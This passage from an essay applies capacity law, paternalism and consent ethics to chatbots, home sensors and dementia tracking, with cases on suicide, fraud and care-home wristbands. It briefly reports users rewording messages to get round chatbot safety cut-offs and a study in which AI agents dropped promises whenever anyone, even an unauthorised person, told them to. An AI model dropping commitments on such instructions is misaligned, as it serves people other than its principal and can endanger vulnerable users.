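- **appreciating** that this risk is hers and not just other people's;
- **reasoning** from the facts and from what she cares about to a decision;
- **expressing a choice.**

Some theorists add having values of one's own, since a person with none would have nothing to reason from.

The law in England and Wales uses a similar test. *From Best Interests to Better Interests?* (2021) sets out the principles of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity until somebody establishes otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help people decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show incapacity. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well.

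To show incapacity, an assessor must find that the person can't understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision. The assessor must also find that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes this inability, so being in love doesn't count as a cause, even if it leads someone to make a terrible decision.

Parliament debated at length the right to make unwise decisions. Baroness Ashton, for the government, invited any member of the House of Lords who had never made an unwise decision to stand up. Lord Brennan proposed an amendment that would have invalidated "wholly irrational" decisions and allowed others to override a decision in order to prevent suicide, but it failed. Lord Christopher worried that several unwise financial decisions in a row could do damage that no single one would.

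*From Best Interests to Better Interests?* argues that the Act's principles don't fit together. People with capacity are allowed to make unwise decisions, but judges tend to give the same wish much less weight once an assessor finds that the person lacks capacity. The assessment therefore matters a great deal, and views about what would be good for the person can influence it. In 2014 a House of Lords committee found that a culture of risk-aversion and paternalism was making it harder for people to exercise their right to make unwise decisions.

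Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law, poses a more radical challenge. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No 1* (2014) distinguishes mental capacity, the skill of making decisions, from legal capacity, the right to make decisions that the law recognises. In the committee's view, a lack of skill never justifies taking away the right.

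The committee therefore rejects tests like the English one. It objects that assessors apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that nobody can accurately assess "the inner-workings of the human mind". In its view, states should support people in making their own decisions. If a person's wishes remain unclear after serious efforts to find out, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not their own idea of the person's best interests. Many states are far from doing this. In 2025, for example, the committee criticised Kiribati because families and others were still making decisions for disabled people (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

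One hard case is a man delirious with fever who tries to walk out of hospital into the snow in his pyjamas. His wish is clear, but following it could kill him. A defender of the committee could reply that his real will, judging by the rest of his life, is to get home alive. That is plausible, but it means somebody else chooses which of his wishes counts, and people who apply a capacity test at least make that choice openly.

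### What a chatbot can tell from text

A chatbot could learn something about each of the four abilities by asking the woman about her pills, but it would miss a good deal by relying on text.

| Ability | What her answers could show | What they could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether she can explain in her own words what the pills do | That she is copying the leaflet, or that a relative is typing |
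| Appreciating | Whether she talks about a stroke as something that could happen to her | That she is agreeing politely and doesn't believe it |
| Reasoning | Whether her reasons fit together and are the same next week | Reasons she would rather keep private |
| Expressing a choice | What she wants | That somebody beside her is telling her what to write |

How fluently someone writes is a poor guide to whether they have capacity. A man recovering from a stroke may write in fragments but know exactly what he wants. Some people with frontal lobe damage can talk sensibly about a risk but can't then act on what they said. A chatbot also can't examine anyone, so it can't establish that an impairment of the mind or brain is causing a person's inability to make the decision, which English law requires before someone is found to lack capacity.

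An assistant may have talked to the same person for months, which gives it one advantage over a doctor with a fifteen-minute appointment. It might notice, for example, that a retired bookkeeper who used to check every bill has started asking what a direct debit is. The cause could be dementia, a new medicine or a bad night. The assistant should mention the change to her and suggest that she see a doctor, but it has no basis for concluding that she can't manage her money.

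The UN committee's doubts about judging what goes on in another person's mind apply even more strongly to software that has only text to go on. A chatbot is better suited to improving someone's capacity than to judging it. It can explain a decision in plain words, take one question at a time, and suggest returning to the decision in the morning, when the person is less tired. English law requires this kind of help before anyone questions a person's capacity, and the committee calls for it in every case.

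### Soft paternalism

Soft paternalism means interfering for a person's good only where the choice is not informed, voluntary or competent. The classic example is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

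1. It is wrong to overrule people for their own good, because this puts someone else's will in place of theirs.
2. A choice made in ignorance, under pressure or without capacity doesn't express the person's own will.
3. So preventing such a choice doesn't overrule the person.
4. If nobody can tell whether a dangerous choice is voluntary, others may interfere briefly to find out.

Hard paternalists dispute the starting point, that overruling people for their own good is wrong. A different problem with the claim about ignorance and pressure is that hardly any choice is fully informed or free of pressure. Feinberg replied that the standard for voluntariness should rise as the harm becomes graver and harder to reverse. But then the same woman may count as competent to accept her pills and incompetent to refuse them. That can be defended as a way of avoiding the worse mistake, but it also lets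 a worried relative keep raising the standard until her refusal fails to meet it.

Preventing an incompetent choice probably still overrules the person making it. A man with advanced dementia who resists being bathed may not understand why he needs a bath, but he has a will, and holding him down frightens him.

Feinberg's argument about brief interference supports a question or a short delay much better than it supports an alert, because an official who has seized a man's arm can let go, but a message to his sister can't be taken back. Mill was also more cautious than his bridge example suggests. He thought that if the danger was only possible, others should warn the man and let him decide, unless he was a child, delirious or too agitated to think. An assistant in the middle of a conversation nearly always has time to warn the user.

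### Hard paternalism

Hard paternalism means interfering for a person's good even where their choice is informed, voluntary and competent. Feinberg and hard paternalists disagree about the step of the four-part proportionality test at which a competent refusal matters. Feinberg thought adults were sovereign over their own lives, much as a state is over its territory. On that view, once a competent adult has refused, their own good is no longer a legitimate aim for coercing them. A hard paternalist weighs the refusal at the final step, where a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Compulsory seat belts are probably the best example for hard paternalism, because the intrusion is tiny, a belt can save a life, and few people have a deep reason for not wearing one.

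In "Paternalism" (1972), Gerald Dworkin offered a limited defence of the practice based on consent. He argued that rational people know they can be short-sighted, weak-willed or distraught, and so would agree in advance to some restrictions as a kind of insurance. He concluded that such restrictions can be justified, but put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. On suicide, he thought rational people would reject an absolute ban but accept an enforced waiting period.

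People would agree to different amounts of monitoring, though. The teacher in the hills would accept much less than his wife would choose for him. It also isn't clear that hypothetical agreement justifies anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote of another theory that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That objection is especially strong when the assistant could have asked the user beforehand and didn't.

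Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Her case rests on several premises, and each is open to challenge.

Conly starts from psychological research showing that people predictably misjudge risks and neglect the future, and so defeat their own goals. Smokers who want a long life are one example, and she would ban cigarettes. A soft paternalist can accept the research and reply that badly mistaken choices were never fully informed. The two sides then disagree mainly about how mistaken a choice must be before others may step in.

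Conly also holds that reaching our goals matters more than choosing the means ourselves. This is true of pension plans for many people. But for some people, running their own lives is itself a goal, and an assistant that took over would defeat that goal while serving their other goals.

Her argument requires that somebody else can tell which choices defeat a person's goals. A government can be fairly sure that smoking defeats the average smoker's goals. An assistant has to be right about one particular user, and the company behind it has its own interests, including avoiding lawsuits.

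Finally, coercion has to work without causing too much harm. An alert is easier to avoid than a ban on selling cigarettes, because a chatbot user can avoid triggering it by saying nothing.

### Four refusals

An 83-year-old man who has fallen twice refuses a fall alarm. He knows that after another fall he could lie on the floor for a day. His late wife wore a pendant alarm in her last year, and he would rather take the risk than live like a patient. He understands the danger, knows it applies to him and has a reason for refusing, so a soft paternalist has no grounds for overruling him.

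Conly's argument is stronger here. If what he wants most is to stay in his own home, a night on the floor could force him to leave it. But he also wants not to feel like a patient, and nobody is in a better position than he is to say which matters more. His assistant should make sure he knows about the alternatives, such as a phone he can operate by voice or a neighbour who knocks each morning. It can raise the subject again if he has another fall, but asking every day would be nagging. It should certainly not switch on fall detection in his speaker without telling him. If he falls and shouts for help, though, calling somebody does not override his refusal, because he refused only the alarm.

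Two days after losing her job, a 34-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she is going to kill herself, that she has the means beside her, and that it must not tell anyone. Nearly every argument for paternalism supports some intervention here. Mill made an exception for people too agitated to reflect, Feinberg held that a choice must be most fully voluntary when the harm is irreversible, and Gerald Dworkin proposed a waiting period for cases like hers.

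Her wish to die doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. She may pass all four parts of the test, and the UN committee insists that people's autonomy deserves respect even in a crisis. The better argument for intervening is that nobody can tell at midnight whether her decision is settled, and she can't undo it if it isn't. That justifies keeping her talking, asking her to put any means of suicide out of reach, and pressing her to call someone. Sending the police is much harder to justify this way, because it might lead to hospital treatment against her will, which does far more than delay her decision. The argument is also weaker for a man who has had passing thoughts of suicide for twenty years and has no plan to act on them.

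A man of 71 in Oregon is dying of motor neurone disease and is considering an assisted death, which is lawful there. He asks a chatbot how the process works and how to tell his sons. A classifier may pick up much the same words in his messages as in the woman's, but his situation is very different. Under Oregon law, two doctors must agree that he is terminally ill and able to decide, and he must request the assisted death more than once. The law doesn't make his choice right, but those steps are evidence that it is informed and settled, and the woman's case lacks that evidence.

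Conly's kind of paternalism gives no reason to stop him either, unless living as long as possible is one of his goals. A paternalist who thinks more life would be good for him whatever he wants has to explain why that good outweighs his own judgement of his last months. The chatbot should answer his questions. It can't check that he is ill or lives in Oregon, but explaining the legal process does little harm if he has lied, whereas instructions for ending his life could do great harm.

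Pressure from other people would change the case. If he writes that his elder son keeps mentioning the cost of his care, the chatbot should ask whether he feels pushed and suggest that he talk to his doctor alone. If he says he can't wait for the doctors and will do it himself tonight, he may be in the same kind of crisis as the woman.

A 76-year-old widow with early Alzheimer's disease has an AI agent that manages her email and bank account. Every week she asks it to send $400 to a man she met online, who says he is an engineer stuck on an oil rig. His photographs appear on other websites under three different names. The agent may have better evidence than a doctor would, because it can see both the emails and the payments.

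Her diagnosis matters less than it seems to, because a healthy woman of 40 could be deceived in the same way. She wants to help an engineer, and if there is no engineer, she is in the position of Mill's man on the bridge. So the agent should show her the photographs and hold the next payment for a day, since a hold is easy to reverse and money sent to a fraudster often can't be recovered. Even Feinberg would allow such a brief delay. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities upholds disabled people's right to control their own money and to take risks, but it also calls for safeguards against undue influence, and counts deception and manipulation among the signs of it.

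The case becomes hard if she looks at the photographs and wants to pay anyway. If she says he is probably a crook but his letters are the best part of her week, she may be making an unwise decision that she is entitled to make. If she agrees that such frauds exist but can't believe this man is committing one, she may be failing to appreciate her situation. Many victims without dementia fail in the same way, so neither the agent nor a doctor could easily tell whether the cause is Alzheimer's or infatuation.

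Lord Christopher's worry also applies. She can afford any single payment, but a year of them comes to $20,800. The agent could show her the running total and offer to let her set a monthly limit. Taking away her control of the account would stop the payments at once, but it would leave her dependent on whoever took it over. If that were a nephew with debts, she might be no safer.

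## Consent given in advance, by a relative, and withdrawn

The widow could have settled much of this herself if, a year earlier, she had told her agent to delay any payment to a person she had never met. An intrusion that somebody has agreed to needs far less justification than one that others impose. But the agreement has to be valid, and for monitoring that requires four things:

- **Information.** The person knows what the system records, who sees it, what triggers an alert and how often the alerts are wrong.
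- **Freedom.** Nobody has pressed them into it. A father whose children offer him a camera or a care home may accept the camera without really agreeing to it.
- **Capacity.** They are able to decide about the monitoring.
- **A way to stop.** They can end the monitoring later without losing something else they depend on, such as reminders to take their medicine.

Even people with very little freedom can give consent of this quality. In *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, Johnson, Birken and colleagues recruited patients who had been detained in English psychiatric hospitals. Patients received an information sheet and had at least 24 hours to think about it. The researchers then assessed their capacity, told them they could withdraw at any stage, and asked for written consent. Two people later wanted all their data removed, and the researchers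 left it out.

A new chatbot user accepts the terms in a few seconds, usually for a reason unrelated to safety. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, cite an interview study of people who confided in chatbots about their mental health. None had first used a chatbot for that purpose, and several had started with programming questions. A therapist explains the limits of confidentiality before a client says anything sensitive, but these users came to discuss their mental health without any such explanation.

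The system also changes after the user has accepted it. Someone who joined ChatGPT in its early days did so before OpenAI's investigators were looking for signs of self-harm. A woman might accept a microphone because it can hear her fall, and a later update might make it listen for slurred speech or low mood as well. Leaving it plugged in doesn't mean she has agreed to the new monitoring.

Weak consent can also make monitoring less effective. Pendse and colleagues describe users who felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety mechanisms suddenly cut off a subject. Some of them learned to word their messages to get round the restriction. The researchers propose that when a conversation first turns to mental health, the chatbot explain its role, including what it can and can't do. It would then ask what kind of support the user wants and keep the answers as standing instructions.

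Pendse and colleagues also report that distress makes it harder to take in new information and easier to accept whatever an apparent authority says, so a user who is crying at midnight is in a poor position to choose her privacy settings. It would probably be better to give her a two-sentence explanation then and the full one on a calmer day.

### Instructions for a future crisis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines an advance directive as instructions that people leave for medical decisions they may later be unable to make. A psychiatric advance directive covers a mental health crisis. It might name a drug the person can't tolerate, or a sister who should look after the children. In a joint crisis plan, the patient and clinicians work out the instructions together.

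Several trials have measured whether such plans reduce compulsory admission to psychiatric hospital.

| Trial | Kind of plan | Compulsory admissions with a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England, 160 people | Joint crisis plan | 13% (including compulsory treatment) | 27% |
| Four English health trusts, 569 people | Joint crisis plan | 18% | 20% |
| Zurich | Crisis plan, then a phone call every four weeks | 28% | 43% |
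| France, 394 people | Directive written with a peer worker's help | 27% | 40% |
| Three areas of England, 80 people | Crisis plan, then monthly contact | 26% | 32% |

Joint crisis plans looked excellent in the first study, *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) then tested them with 64 mental health teams and found that they made almost no difference. Some teams did not carry out the scheme fully. They wrote the plans in routine review meetings that took little account of what patients wanted, and according to Johnson and colleagues, hardly anybody looked at the plans again.

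In the Zurich programme, which was meant to prevent this, a psychologist rang each patient every four weeks for two years to go over the warning signs. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the two groups dropped out at different rates. Johnson and colleagues adapted the programme for England, but their trial was too small to show whether it worked.

The French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022), is stronger evidence. Trained peer workers, who have usually had a mental illness themselves, helped patients write their directives and share them with relatives and psychiatrists. Overall hospital admissions did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the directives seem to have reduced compulsion more than they reduced admissions. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites a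 pooled analysis of earlier trials in which such plans cut involuntary commitments by 25%.

Staff can also read a plan and ignore it. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reports an audit of 13 people who had joint crisis plans and were still admitted to hospital. Four of them experienced coercion that their plans had explicitly ruled out.

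### Tying oneself to the mast

A self-binding directive lets people agree in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse when the time comes, whereas an ordinary directive lets them refuse things in advance. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but few people have completed one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

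Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 565 people on a British charity's mailing list, and 82% were in favour. Nearly all supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 12% against, two in five said that their thinking when unwell was valid too. Fewer than 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, so the 82% may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general. The survey does show that some people want compulsory treatment for themselves, which poses a problem for the UN disability committee's view that such treatment always violates a patient's rights.

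*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises the main objection, which is that the contract may take effect while the person still has capacity. The contract is partly intended to do this, because a man who feels a manic episode coming on wants help before he has sold the car, and at that stage he may pass every test of capacity.

Whether it is wise to bind oneself in advance depends on how well one can foresee the situation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues, about choices over personal data, that people who expect a temptation do well to limit their own options, for example by leaving their credit cards at home when they go to a casino, while people who are unsure about the future do better to stay flexible. A nurse who has had four manic episodes knows roughly what the fifth will be like, so she has good reason to bind herself. A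 man who has just learned that he has dementia doesn't know how he will feel about a camera in three years, so he should leave himself room to change his mind.

### Directives for a chatbot

In *Delusions by design?* (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues propose building such instructions into chatbots as "digital advance statements" for people with psychotic disorders. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes a plan that the patient would write, ideally with a clinician. It would list the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and give the AI permission to intervene gently if they returned. It could also include a message from the patient for the chatbot to show them when they are losing touch with reality.

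Pendse and colleagues would invite all users to write a directive, since some people with no history of psychosis have reportedly developed it while using chatbots. They would also have the chatbot ask about friends and social life, so that it can later steer users who are becoming dependent on it back towards other people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) more modestly suggests that a chatbot ask whether a user in crisis already has a plan for handling it, and offer to help write one if not.

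An assistant could solve one problem with keeping these plans on paper. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* points out that nobody may be able to get at the document during a crisis, but an assistant would already have the plan if the crisis began in a conversation with it. However, every plan in the table above involved human help, and nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's version works. Francis and colleagues mention a study in which talking about warning signs gave some participants urges to harm themselves, which is a good reason not to have patients write their plans with only a chatbot to help.

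Suppose the nurse has written a plan: "When I'm ill I think the radio is talking about me. If I say so, show me this, ask if I've slept, and tell me to ring Tom." At three in the morning she tells the assistant that the radio has mentioned her again, and it shows her the plan. She replies that this time it's true and orders the assistant to delete the plan.

An ordinary directive would let her change the plan. A self-binding directive would hold her to it if she had lost capacity, but the assistant can't establish that. She could settle this at set-up by choosing a two-day delay before any change takes effect. The delay would bind her lightly, and only to steps she has picked. She could reasonably include a message to Tom among those steps, an advance choice like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. Hospital treatment against her will belongs in a directive she makes with her doctors.

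An assistant must also know who besides the user may change the plan. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplace chats with several participants. The larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, including people with no right to release them from it. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. An explicit rule about who could release the agent mostly fixed the first problem. The study used only scripted chats about office work, but the first problem could be dangerous in a shared home. A controlling husband could cancel his wife's instruction to contact her sister just by typing that she no longer wants it.

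### When a relative agrees

The Alzheimer's Society's *Can I install CCTV at home* explains who may agree to a camera for a person with dementia in England and Wales. If the person can make the decision, it is theirs, even if the whole family disagrees. If they can't, the decision may be made by an attorney (somebody the person appointed earlier for this purpose), a court-appointed deputy, a professional such as a social worker, or in some circumstances a relative.

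When someone can't make the decision about monitoring themselves, the best-interests rule of the Mental Capacity Act applies. Whoever decides should consider whether the decision can wait until the person may be able to make it, what the person wanted in the past, and what the person says now, because someone who can't make a decision may still have an opinion about it. A pressure pad by the front door is less restrictive than a camera, because it detects when a man goes out but doesn't film him. If only a camera will work, the family should put it only where it's needed, and never where he washes, dresses or uses the toilet.

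The daughter who makes this decision usually has an interest of her own, because a camera would ease her worry. Her worry isn't selfish, and her father may care about it enough that he would have accepted the camera for her sake. She still has reason to find out what he would want, because she can easily mistake her own relief for his benefit.

She could tell them apart by imagining a device that protects him equally well but shows her less, such as a sensor that sends a message only when he falls. If she still prefers the camera because she likes to look in on him from work, the pictures are for her, and his best interests don't justify them. She could also ask somebody with less at stake, like a social worker or a brother who lives abroad, to review the decision.

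A relative's agreement covers only what the relative knew about. In practice, it lapses if the company adds a new function or if the person being monitored regains the ability to decide for themselves.

### Mr Jenkins and the wristband

*Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (Liougas and Grigorovich, April 2026) describes Robert Jenkins, a fictional 83-year-old with moderate dementia who lives in a care home. The two Canadian researchers created him from the findings of a larger project, so his case illustrates how consent goes wrong but can't show how often it does.

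Jenkins walks a lot, sometimes to other floors, and staff can't always find him when he needs his medicine. The home introduces wristbands that show where each resident is. He can't give informed consent, so his daughter enthusiastically gives it for him. At first he seems to like the band, which he takes for a watch. After a few days he starts pulling it off and becomes upset when staff put it back. Eventually he turns away, shakes his head, clasps his hands, goes red and breathes fast. The staff don't know what to do. Because his daughter has agreed and the home has told them the band is for safety, they fasten it to his ankle, where he is less likely to notice it.

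Liougas and Grigorovich object that the home treated the daughter's signature as permanent permission and the resident's distress as a compliance problem. They want "ongoing assent", which means checking whether he is comfortable, recognising bodily signs of refusal, and revisiting the decision if he keeps refusing. Ontario law partly supports them. A substitute decision-maker there must consider a person's present wishes as well as earlier ones, but care homes often follow the relative's preference without asking whether it matches the resident's.

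His early liking for the band proves little about consent, which requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to. He was happy to wear a watch, but he had not agreed to be tracked. His later distress is better evidence of what he wants, even though he may not understand the band any better by then, because he can object to wearing it without knowing what it does.

It's still unclear what he is objecting to. The strap may itch, or he may dislike the nurse who fastens it. This uncertainty is a reason to take the band off and find out, perhaps by trying a looser strap or, with his knowledge, a tag sewn into his cardigan. Moving the band to his ankle would leave his reason unknown and take away his only way of saying no.

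Some residents would be in real danger without tracking, for instance if the home stands beside a main road. Staff may then have to override a resident's refusal for a time, but they should do so openly and only after trying a door alarm or a walk with the resident each afternoon. But Jenkins mostly goes to other floors. Besides keeping him safe, the home wanted to measure how residents spend their time and to develop software that predicts falls. His daughter agreed because she thought the band would keep him safer, and that reason doesn't justify collecting data for software that may never help him.

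### The earlier self and the present one

Suppose Jenkins had chosen the wristband himself, before he developed dementia. People with bipolar disorder who plan ahead for an episode usually recover from it and can then say whether they are glad of the plan. People with dementia seldom get that chance, so others must decide whether to follow the earlier wish or the present one.

Ronald Dworkin framed this dispute in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and struck a visiting medical student as remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and argued that her doctors should respect it.

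*The problem of value change* explains Dworkin's reasons. Margo's pleasure in painting belongs to her experiential interests, which concern how life feels from day to day. Her critical interests concern whether her life as a whole goes well by her own standards, and he thought these mattered more. He also held that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. On his view, Margo can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the decisions she made when she could.

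The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* attributes to her the view that dementia can change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who wrote the directive. If so, following it would mean imposing one person's wishes on another. But *Research Advance Directives* argues that a directive can have moral authority even if the two are not strictly the same person. Few families would accept that their mother has become someone else. Dresser also argues, without relying on identity, that healthy people know little about what living with dementia will be like, and that carers owe their main duty to the patient who can be happy or frightened today.

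The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges Dworkin from a different direction in "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999). She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. A man who wants a biscuit will forget about it once someone distracts him. If he is ashamed when others dress him and thinks he would be a lesser man if he stopped minding, he holds a value. He may need help working out how to live by that value, but Jaworska thinks holding it entitles his present wishes to respect as his own decisions.

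The case of a 79-year-old retired architect tests all three views. When she learned that she had dementia, she agreed to a camera in her kitchen because she wanted to stay at home as long as possible. Two years later she hangs a tea towel over it every morning and tells her son, "I won't be spied on in my own house."

Dworkin's argument seems to support the camera only as a means of keeping her at home, which was one of her critical interests, and she may have cared about privacy all her life as well. Dresser would give most weight to how much the camera upsets her now. On Jaworska's view, her son should ask whether she is expressing a value or only reacting to a red light that bothers her. Her words seem to express a value, probably one she has long held. If so, her earlier and present wishes conflict less than they seem to, and all three views point towards taking the camera down, provided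 something else can keep her safe at home.

She arguably hasn't withdrawn her consent. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which concerns directives to withhold food and drink in late dementia, argues that reaching for food doesn't revoke such a directive, because a person must understand what she is revoking. By the same reasoning, her use of the tea towel doesn't revoke her consent. But her son can see that the arrangement is making her miserable without finding that she has revoked anything. The stakes are also much lower than in Margo's case. Treating Margo against her directive, or letting her die because of it, can't be put right, while a camera turned off tonight can be turned on again next week.

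*Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* proposes that carers treat earlier wishes as informative rather than prescriptive, and this seems right for cameras. The architect's son knows from her old instruction that she dreaded leaving home. So he should switch the camera off and see whether a stove shut-off and a sensor on the front door are enough. If they aren't, and the realistic alternative is a care home she would hate more, he may have to bring back some form of monitoring. He should choose the form she minds least, tell her about it whenever she asks, and set a date to reconsider.

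Conversely, a man who refused all cameras when he was well may now enjoy waving to his granddaughter through one. Dworkin's view gives some reason to take the camera away. That is hard to accept over a pleasure so harmless, though he may not realise that the camera also records him when she isn't there.

### Other people in the room

Monitoring can also collect information about people who never agreed to it. A camera in the architect's kitchen films the care worker who makes her lunch, the neighbour who drops in, and her grandson. A chatbot learns about people who have never used it, such as a user's sister whose drinking the user describes.

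Visitors can leave if somebody tells them about the camera. The care worker may lose her job if she refuses, so her agreement is less free than theirs, however clearly the family explains the device. The family owes her notice before her first shift, a limit on what they use the recordings for, and somewhere to take a private phone call. Keeping the camera out of the bathroom protects both her and the architect.

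Families sometimes want a camera because they distrust a carer. The Alzheimer's Society advises them to pass recordings of abuse or neglect to social services, and otherwise not to share them widely. A specific suspicion can justify secretly watching the carer for a time, but general unease about strangers doesn't.

Staff in the homes that Liougas and Grigorovich describe have to make the system work and may wear tracking tags themselves. They received minimal training and didn't know how to respond when a resident refused. An overstretched care worker had to fasten the band on Jenkins and then calm him down, because the managers wanted data and the families wanted safety.

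### What to ask, and when to stop

At set-up, an assistant should put its questions to the person it will watch, even if a relative is paying and will answer some of them:

- What would you like me to watch for, and what should I leave alone?
- Whom may I tell if I'm worried, and is there anyone I should never tell?
- If you seem ill or confused and tell me to stop, what should I do?
- Who besides you may change these instructions?
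- Who else lives here or works here, and do they know about me?

The user should be able to answer "I don't know yet" and start with the least intrusive setting.

The assistant should go through the answers again every few months, and after an alert, a new diagnosis or a change in who receives its reports. Any new monitoring feature should stay off until the user agrees to it. Asking much more often would annoy users, and people who see the same question every week soon agree without reading it.

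When the user says "stop", the assistant should stop at once and ask for reasons afterwards, if at all. It should do the same when a person with dementia covers the lens or keeps pulling off the band. If a relative relies on the device, the assistant may tell them it's off, so that nobody trusts a sensor that isn't working, but it needn't pass on what the person said. The assistant may continue monitoring only to deal with an emergency that has already begun, or because the user chose a delay in advance, as the nurse did.

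## Watching older people at home and in care

If the architect's son replaces her kitchen camera with a stove shut-off and a door sensor, he will learn much less about her day, and she may be just as safe. Families and care homes face many choices like this, so they need to know what each device reveals and which harms it can prevent.

### What each device reveals

The table lists the main devices roughly in order of how much they usually reveal, starting with the least.

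| Device | What it reveals | What it can help prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door sensor | When a door opens | Getting lost outdoors, if somebody responds quickly | Who went out, and why |
| Bed sensor | Whether the person is lying down, sitting up or out of bed, and often how they sleep | A fall while getting up, if help is close by | Everything away from the bed |
| Motion sensors | Movement between rooms, and changes in routine | An illness going unnoticed | The reason for the change |
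| Radar or lidar | Position, movement and falls, without a recognisable picture | Hours on the floor after a fall | Anything behind furniture |
| Location tag | Where the person is and has been | Getting lost | Why the person has stopped moving |
| Microphone | Conversations, coughs, visitors and mood | A cry for help going unheard | A silent collapse |
| Camera | Everything in view, including visitors and carers | Hours on the floor, or abuse by a carer | Rooms without a camera |
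| AI companion that reports to the family | What the person thinks, fears and says about other people | Distress or confusion going unnoticed | Whatever the person doesn't mention |

Several of these devices can detect a fall, but some reveal much more than others. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025), by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, compares them. Thermal cameras show people clearly enough to identify them and see what they are doing. Radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses, track a person's movements without producing such an image. The researchers recommend that carers choose the system that collects the least data and intrudes least when several work about equally well.

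An anonymous signal protects people's privacy from strangers but does little to protect it from their families. If a man lives alone, his daughter knows that the movements the radar tracks are his.

How the data is handled can also change which device is more intrusive. The researchers consider video far less of a problem if software only checks it for falls than if it plays on a screen in the nurses' room, where visitors might see it. By the same reasoning, a camera that discards its pictures may intrude less than a motion sensor that sends a daughter a list of her father's trips to the toilet.

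Some devices are also easier to avoid. The father can take off a bracelet, but he can avoid a radar unit in his bedroom only by leaving the room, and he may forget that it's there. A hidden device spares him the embarrassment of visitors noticing it, but also makes it harder for him to object.

### New devices in 2026

Several of the newer products avoid cameras. Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families*, describes a system that alerts relatives when an ageing parent's routine changes. Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, built it after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. Such a system would probably have helped her, but it would also have made it harder to keep the fall to herself, and some people keep quiet about a fall because they fear their children will make them move.

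Tuya Smart's Doova is a home robot that rolls over to a person who calls for help and connects the family by live video. The video call is easy to justify because the person has asked for help, but it is harder to justify what the robot's mobile camera can see the rest of the time. Knutsson (2026), in *AI robot for seniors can alert family after a call for help*, reports that important privacy questions about the robot remain unanswered.

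Sensi, the listening device that Steven Blum uses for his father, shows how monitoring can spread beyond its original purpose. Home Instead, a home care company that uses it, lists the words and sounds that trigger it. They include falls, calls for help and sounds of pain, but also low mood, talk of self-harm, sleep problems, signs of cognitive decline, and "positive interactions" between the client and the carer. A family that buys the device because of falls also gets an assessment of the father's mood and his carer's manner, even though the danger of a fall doesn't justify recording whether he gets on with his carer.

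A companion that summarises the day for relatives may intrude even more, because the person confides in something that sounds like a friend. Suppose a widow tells her companion that she is dreading Christmas with her son-in-law. A summary that passes this on could spoil Christmas without making her safer. If she has agreed to reports at all, they should cover only the subjects she chose, such as whether she has eaten, and she should be able to read each one before it is sent.

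### Watching someone who can't agree

*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* also asks when staff may monitor a person without valid consent. The clearest case for going ahead is a hospital patient with advanced dementia who is likely to fall, doesn't recognise the danger and can't give consent. The researchers would put an unobtrusive sensor by his bed that alerts the nurses when he starts to get up. They attach several conditions:

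- The patient must be likely to benefit.
- The system should store only the data it needs, and delete them after a set time.
- Staff should tell relatives and visitors about it where they can.
- They should reconsider it whenever the patient's health changes.
- When the alarm sounds, they should help him do what he was trying to do rather than put him back to bed.

The last condition matters most to the patient. If he wants to use the toilet, the same alarm can bring somebody to walk with him or to make him lie down again. The researchers explain that under the Swiss Civil Code, a sensor doesn't itself count as a restriction of movement, but what staff do in response to it can.

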